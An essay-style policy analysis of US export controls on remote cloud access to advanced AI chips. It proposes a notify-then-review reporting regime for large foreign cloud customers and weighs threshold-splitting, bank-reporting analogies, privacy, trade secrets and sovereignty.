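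BIS may not have the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control cloud services. A data centre that challenged the rule in court could cite that earlier view against BIS. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by mid-November, and the bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

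The rule appears not to cover chips inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a provider that installs a chip in Virginia does none of these. A Chinese company could rent that chip without triggering the new licence requirement.

In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report any foreign customer's training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had to report within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it, and give the customer's identity and the expected size and dates of the training run. Commerce could also have restricted or prohibited accounts for particular foreign persons or countries. The proposal was close to a notify-then-review regime, except that the customer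 would not have had to wait.

Commerce had not finalised the proposal when the Biden administration ended, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that called for the training reports. The identification requirement is based on an older order, which Trump signed the day before his first term ended. The Cloud Security Act, a House bill from June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)).

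### The regime step by step

The November 2026 rule requires a licence only for rentals above a limit, so officials learn little about those below it. A notify-then-review regime could cover large foreign customers who don't need a licence, inside the United States and abroad.

Before renting out a large cluster, the provider would check the customer's registration, find out who owns the company and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, and ask who will log in. Small customers could skip this, since a company that rents eight chips for a week can't train a large model.

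The provider would then watch for use above a threshold. Customers usually reserve big clusters weeks ahead, so most notices could arrive before the work begins. The billing system could raise an alert when customers whose use grows gradually cross the threshold.

The threshold should count total computation as well as capacity. The limit of 12 million TPP applies to the chips a customer can use at once, so a customer can rent for years without exceeding it. If each H100 achieves 40 percent of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, 750 of them, which fall just under the limit, perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in four months. Training Kimi K2, the Chinese model discussed earlier, took about that many. A second threshold for total computation over, say, 12 months would catch long rentals that the capacity limit misses.

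The notice could be short, covering the customer and its owners, the number and type of chips, the dates, the location, the stated purpose, and any other provider the customer says it is using. Officials would have ten days to release the notice, send the provider one set of questions, or suspend the rental.

The customer would not necessarily have to wait for officials to finish their review. If a 60-day job starts when the provider files the notice and officials suspend it on the tenth day, the customer has completed only a sixth of the training. Letting jobs start immediately would spare harmless customers the delay. To stop a customer from taking a partly trained model, the provider could limit how much data leaves the cluster until officials release the notice. The limit would inconvenience some customers, because a model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes, and many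 customers routinely transfer that much data.

A customer who has reserved 1,800 chips at $2 per chip-hour would pay $86,400 a day for idle hardware during a suspension. Suspensions should therefore expire after perhaps 30 days unless officials impose a licence requirement. Under the November rule, BIS can impose one on hardware abroad by sending an inform notice. It would need new legal authority to do the same for chips inside the United States.

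After the release, the provider would report any large change, such as a new owner or a doubling of the order. This is much easier than a post-shipment verification, which requires someone to travel to the site and check serial numbers, because the provider knows which chips are running and which account is using them.

### What a provider can see

Providers already collect a good deal of information in order to send bills and keep their networks running.

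| What the provider has | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Registration papers and identity documents | Who signed the contract | Who will benefit from the work |
| Payment records | Which account pays, and how much | Who supplied the money |
| Chip-hours | The most computation the customer can have done | What the computation was for |
| Traffic between the chips | Whether they work on one large job or many small ones | Whether the job is a language model or a climate simulation |
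| Traffic leaving the data centre | Where users connect from, and how much data they move | What the data contain, and where users behind a relay really are |

Chip-hours are the most reliable of these, because the customer can't fake them without the provider's help. The provider can use them to estimate how much computation a customer did without opening the customer's files. For example, a customer who uses 1,000 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chips can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, or about 10²⁴ at 40 percent efficiency.

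A cloud provider can partly infer from network traffic what kind of work a customer is running. In a conventional training run, all the chips exchange corrections at every step, so the provider sees regular bursts across the whole cluster. When a finished model answers questions, small groups of chips work independently, and the load tends to rise and fall with users' daily activity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that providers can use such non-confidential information to distinguish large-scale training from other use and to estimate its size.

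This probably works better for a cooperative customer than for one trying to hide its work, which can add meaningless traffic or run two jobs at once. Reinforcement learning is also harder to distinguish from ordinary use than other training, because the model spends much of its time producing answers.

Under the November rule, BIS exempts data centres that serve restricted customers only with "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social media use to suggest products or posts, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, but a customer can train both kinds of system on the same chips. The provider can't see the purpose of the work without reading the customer's code or data, so it would find it hard to tell the two apart and would have to rely largely on the customer's word.

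### One job, three providers

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants 1,800 H100 chips for 60 days. At one data centre, the chips would total 28.5 million TPP, more than twice the limit. The company instead rents 600 chips from each of three unrelated providers, in Johor, Jakarta and Frankfurt. Each provider supplies 9.5 million TPP and stays below the limit if it has no other customers from restricted countries.

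BIS anticipated part of this by adding up the computing power in "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". The definition clearly covers three connected sites run by one operator. It is less clear whether it covers sites run by three competitors when a customer connects them, and none of the competitors would know about the connection.

Training across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had separate groups of chips train their own copies of a model and combine the results only every 500 steps. If a step takes ten seconds, the three sites exchange data about every 83 minutes. Sending a copy of a 30-billion-weight model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 48 seconds, so the connection is idle most of the time. In 2024 the start-up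 Prime Intellect used a related method to train a 10-billion-weight model on three continents. Leading models are much larger, and larger runs are harder to split. The cloud customer could also divide the work more simply, by generating training data in Johor, pre-training in Jakarta and testing in Frankfurt.

Now suppose providers had to report every foreign customer above 2 million TPP, or about 126 H100 chips, and the company rented through a different firm at each site. The government's pooled reports might look like this.

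| | Johor | Jakarta | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Trading firm in Singapore | Software firm in Dubai | Consultancy in Dublin |
| Chips | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| TPP | 9.5 million | 9.5 million | 9.5 million |
| Rental period | 1 March to 29 April | 1 March to 29 April | 1 March to 29 April |
| Paying account | Bank in Hong Kong | Same account | Same account |
| Outside traffic | Bursts every 83 minutes | Same times | Same times |

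No single row proves anything, and each provider sees only one column. Together, the reports show a job of about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations and one payer behind three unfamiliar names. Officials would have good reason to ask who owns the Hong Kong account. They should ask before suspending anything, because many companies rent from several providers to get a better price or to guard against outages.

To stay below the lower threshold, the company would need 15 providers with 120 chips each. It would have to negotiate 15 contracts and coordinate 15 sites, and one reused telephone number could link them. A determined customer might still manage it. Lowering the threshold further makes splitting harder but also produces more reports about harmless customers.

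The pooling has to happen in a government office or a trusted clearing house, because rival providers can't reasonably show one another their customer lists. Providers also need to record the same identifiers. If one records a company's registration number and another only its trading name, a computer may never match the two records.

### Resellers, subsidiaries and foreign clouds

Many customers rent chips through a reseller, which leases a large block from a data centre and divides it among its clients. The data centre may know only the reseller. BIS avoids this problem in its notice procedure for chips by excluding distributors, but a cloud rule that excluded resellers would shut out a large part of the market.

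The November rule applies to indirect access too. According to National Law Review, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer in a permitted country that uses the chips to train or supply models for a company in a restricted one. If the data centre won't provide enough information and the exporter can't resolve the doubt, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use.

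Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give anyone the right to ask these questions. In a notice regime, the data centre's operator could require resellers to name any client above the threshold and cut off resellers that refuse. The 2024 proposal similarly required American providers to make sure their foreign resellers identified customers.

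Foreign subsidiaries are easy to classify in principle, because the rule uses the same headquarters test as the chip notices. Companies that relocate are harder. The AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and a headquarters test may treat such a company as Singaporean even if its engineers and investors stay the same. Shell companies are harder still, because the registered shareholder may be holding the shares for somebody else. A verification rule catches careless shell companies, and those that lie to pass it leave a false statement that prosecutors can use later.

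Companies on American restricted lists can own unlisted affiliates. The suspended rule on such affiliates was due to take effect in November 2026, but PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists a later notice that extends the suspension. A Senate bill from August 2026 would require BIS to examine whether the American affiliates of listed companies can obtain products that their foreign parents can't (IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*). A cloud provider in Virginia would face the same question if a listed company's American subsidiary wanted to rent computing power.

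The United States can influence foreign providers only as long as they need American technology. A Malaysian data centre that ignores BIS risks losing its next shipment of chips, which is a serious threat to a growing business. The threat matters much less to a provider that has all the chips it needs, and not at all to a Chinese cloud that runs on Huawei's processors. Some customers will move to such providers, where chips will be slower or scarcer. The regime may therefore still delay these customers, but officials will no longer see what they do.

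The November rule also abolished the data centre version of BIS's validated end-user programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That version was one way for BIS to get cooperation in advance.

### What happens when silence is the only offence

Banks have reported on their customers for decades, and their experience shows what can go wrong. An American bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a transaction involves crime, and it can face a large penalty if it doesn't. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failures in its anti-money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. A bank that reports an innocent customer faces no penalty, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report.

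Banks respond by filing many reports. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them, received about 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023, or 12,600 a day. In a survey of 19 banks by their lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4 percent of its reports. This figure somewhat understates the reports' value because investigators can search the database without telling the bank. It also comes from an industry that wants lighter rules. Even so, 4.6 million reports are far more than officials can investigate.

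Előd Takáts explained the mechanism in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). Investigators can't examine every transaction, so they rely on the bank to pick out the suspicious ones. As fines for missed cases rise, the bank reports transactions it considers less and less suspicious. If it reports everything, investigators learn nothing from the fact that it reported a particular customer.

The same incentive would apply to a cloud provider. If filing a notice costs $500 and failing to report a front company brings a $1 million fine, the provider saves money by reporting any customer with more than a one in 2,000 chance of being a front. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging a fee for each report. With the fine unchanged, a $2,000 fee would raise the threshold to one in 400.

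Reviewers can catch fewer front companies when they receive more reports. Suppose providers have 20,000 large foreign customers, 20 of which are fronts, and the government has two full-time reviewers who together work 3,360 hours a year.

| | Selective reporting | Defensive reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 200 | 10,000 |
| Fronts among them | 15 | 19 |
| Time per report | 17 hours | 20 minutes |
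| Assumed chance of recognising a front | 70% | 10% |
| Fronts caught | 10 or 11 | 2 |

The defensive providers report four more fronts, but officials catch eight or nine fewer. The recognition rates are assumptions, and software could raise the second, for example by sorting reports automatically. But the table shows why a government shouldn't judge the regime by the number of reports it receives.

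Measurable thresholds reduce the problem, because a provider that reports every customer above 2 million TPP doesn't have to guess what an official might later find suspicious. Banks have a similar rule for cash transactions above $10,000. Customers began splitting their deposits to avoid the report, and Congress made that a crime. A cloud rule would need the same prohibition. Reports based on suspicion could go into a separate queue, and officials could tell each provider which of its reports had been useful.

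Regulators can also reassure firms that they don't have to report every doubt. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they don't need to document each decision not to file a suspicious activity report. The Cloud Security Act's weakness is under-reporting. If reporting is voluntary, providers that depend on doubtful customers have little reason to report them, so most reports may come from the providers with the best customers.

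Britain's system for banks comes closest to notify-then-review. A bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent and must then hold the transaction. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. If the agency refuses, it has another 31 days to act before the bank may proceed, unless a court extends the period. This is the 1998 default rule with a time limit on the objection, and it would suit cloud customers well.

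Some of the harm from heavy penalties never appears in the reports. Banks have closed the accounts of whole categories of customers, such as money-transfer firms, because serving them wasn't worth the risk. Cloud providers could similarly turn away any customer with a Chinese director, including people who left China to escape its government. A safe harbour for providers that verify a customer properly and file on time would give them less reason to turn these customers away.

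### Privacy, trade secrets and sovereignty

The privacy objection is strongest against identifying every customer. The 2024 proposal covered every foreign account, however small. A provider can't know which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so Americans would also have had to identify themselves. A journalist or a dissident may have good reasons to rent a small server without giving their name.

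Egan and Heim would limit the duty to customers who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced models, and would adjust the threshold as technology changes. This answers most of the objection. At $2 an hour each, 750 chips cost $36,000 a day, so nearly all the customers are companies, and sellers of other expensive equipment already ask companies who owns them. Lowering the threshold weakens this answer. At 2 million TPP, the daily bill is about $6,000, and some university groups would have to identify themselves.

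Companies worry more about secrets. Anyone who reads a notice that a start-up has reserved 5,000 chips from March to June can estimate how large its next model will be and when to expect it. The largest American providers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, also develop or invest in AI models, so they would be watching the traffic of some of their rivals. Heim, Fist and colleagues reply that providers already have most of this information and need not look at code, data or weights. That is true, but the government would now have the information too, and a pooled database would be a valuable target for spies. Officials could reduce the risk by deleting released notices after a few years, but they could then no longer check old names against new intelligence.

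Another commercial objection is that customers will leave American providers for foreign ones. A notice that doesn't delay the work gives an honest customer little reason to move. The November rule gives that customer more reason to move, because its licence threshold is less than half the yearly allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule.

Countries that host the data centres raise the sovereignty objection. Under the American rule, a Malaysian operator has to ask its customers who owns them and give the answers to a foreign supplier, which may have to show them to the US government. European privacy law restricts transfers of personal data abroad, and an operator may be unable to satisfy both American and European law. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. These threats may bring compliance, but they also give those countries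 a reason to buy chips elsewhere when they can.

Egan and Heim propose aligning the rules internationally, since a scheme run by only one country will lose customers to other countries. Host governments could do the checking themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysian officials could compare those figures with the rentals that operators report, and could answer an American question about one customer without naming all the others.
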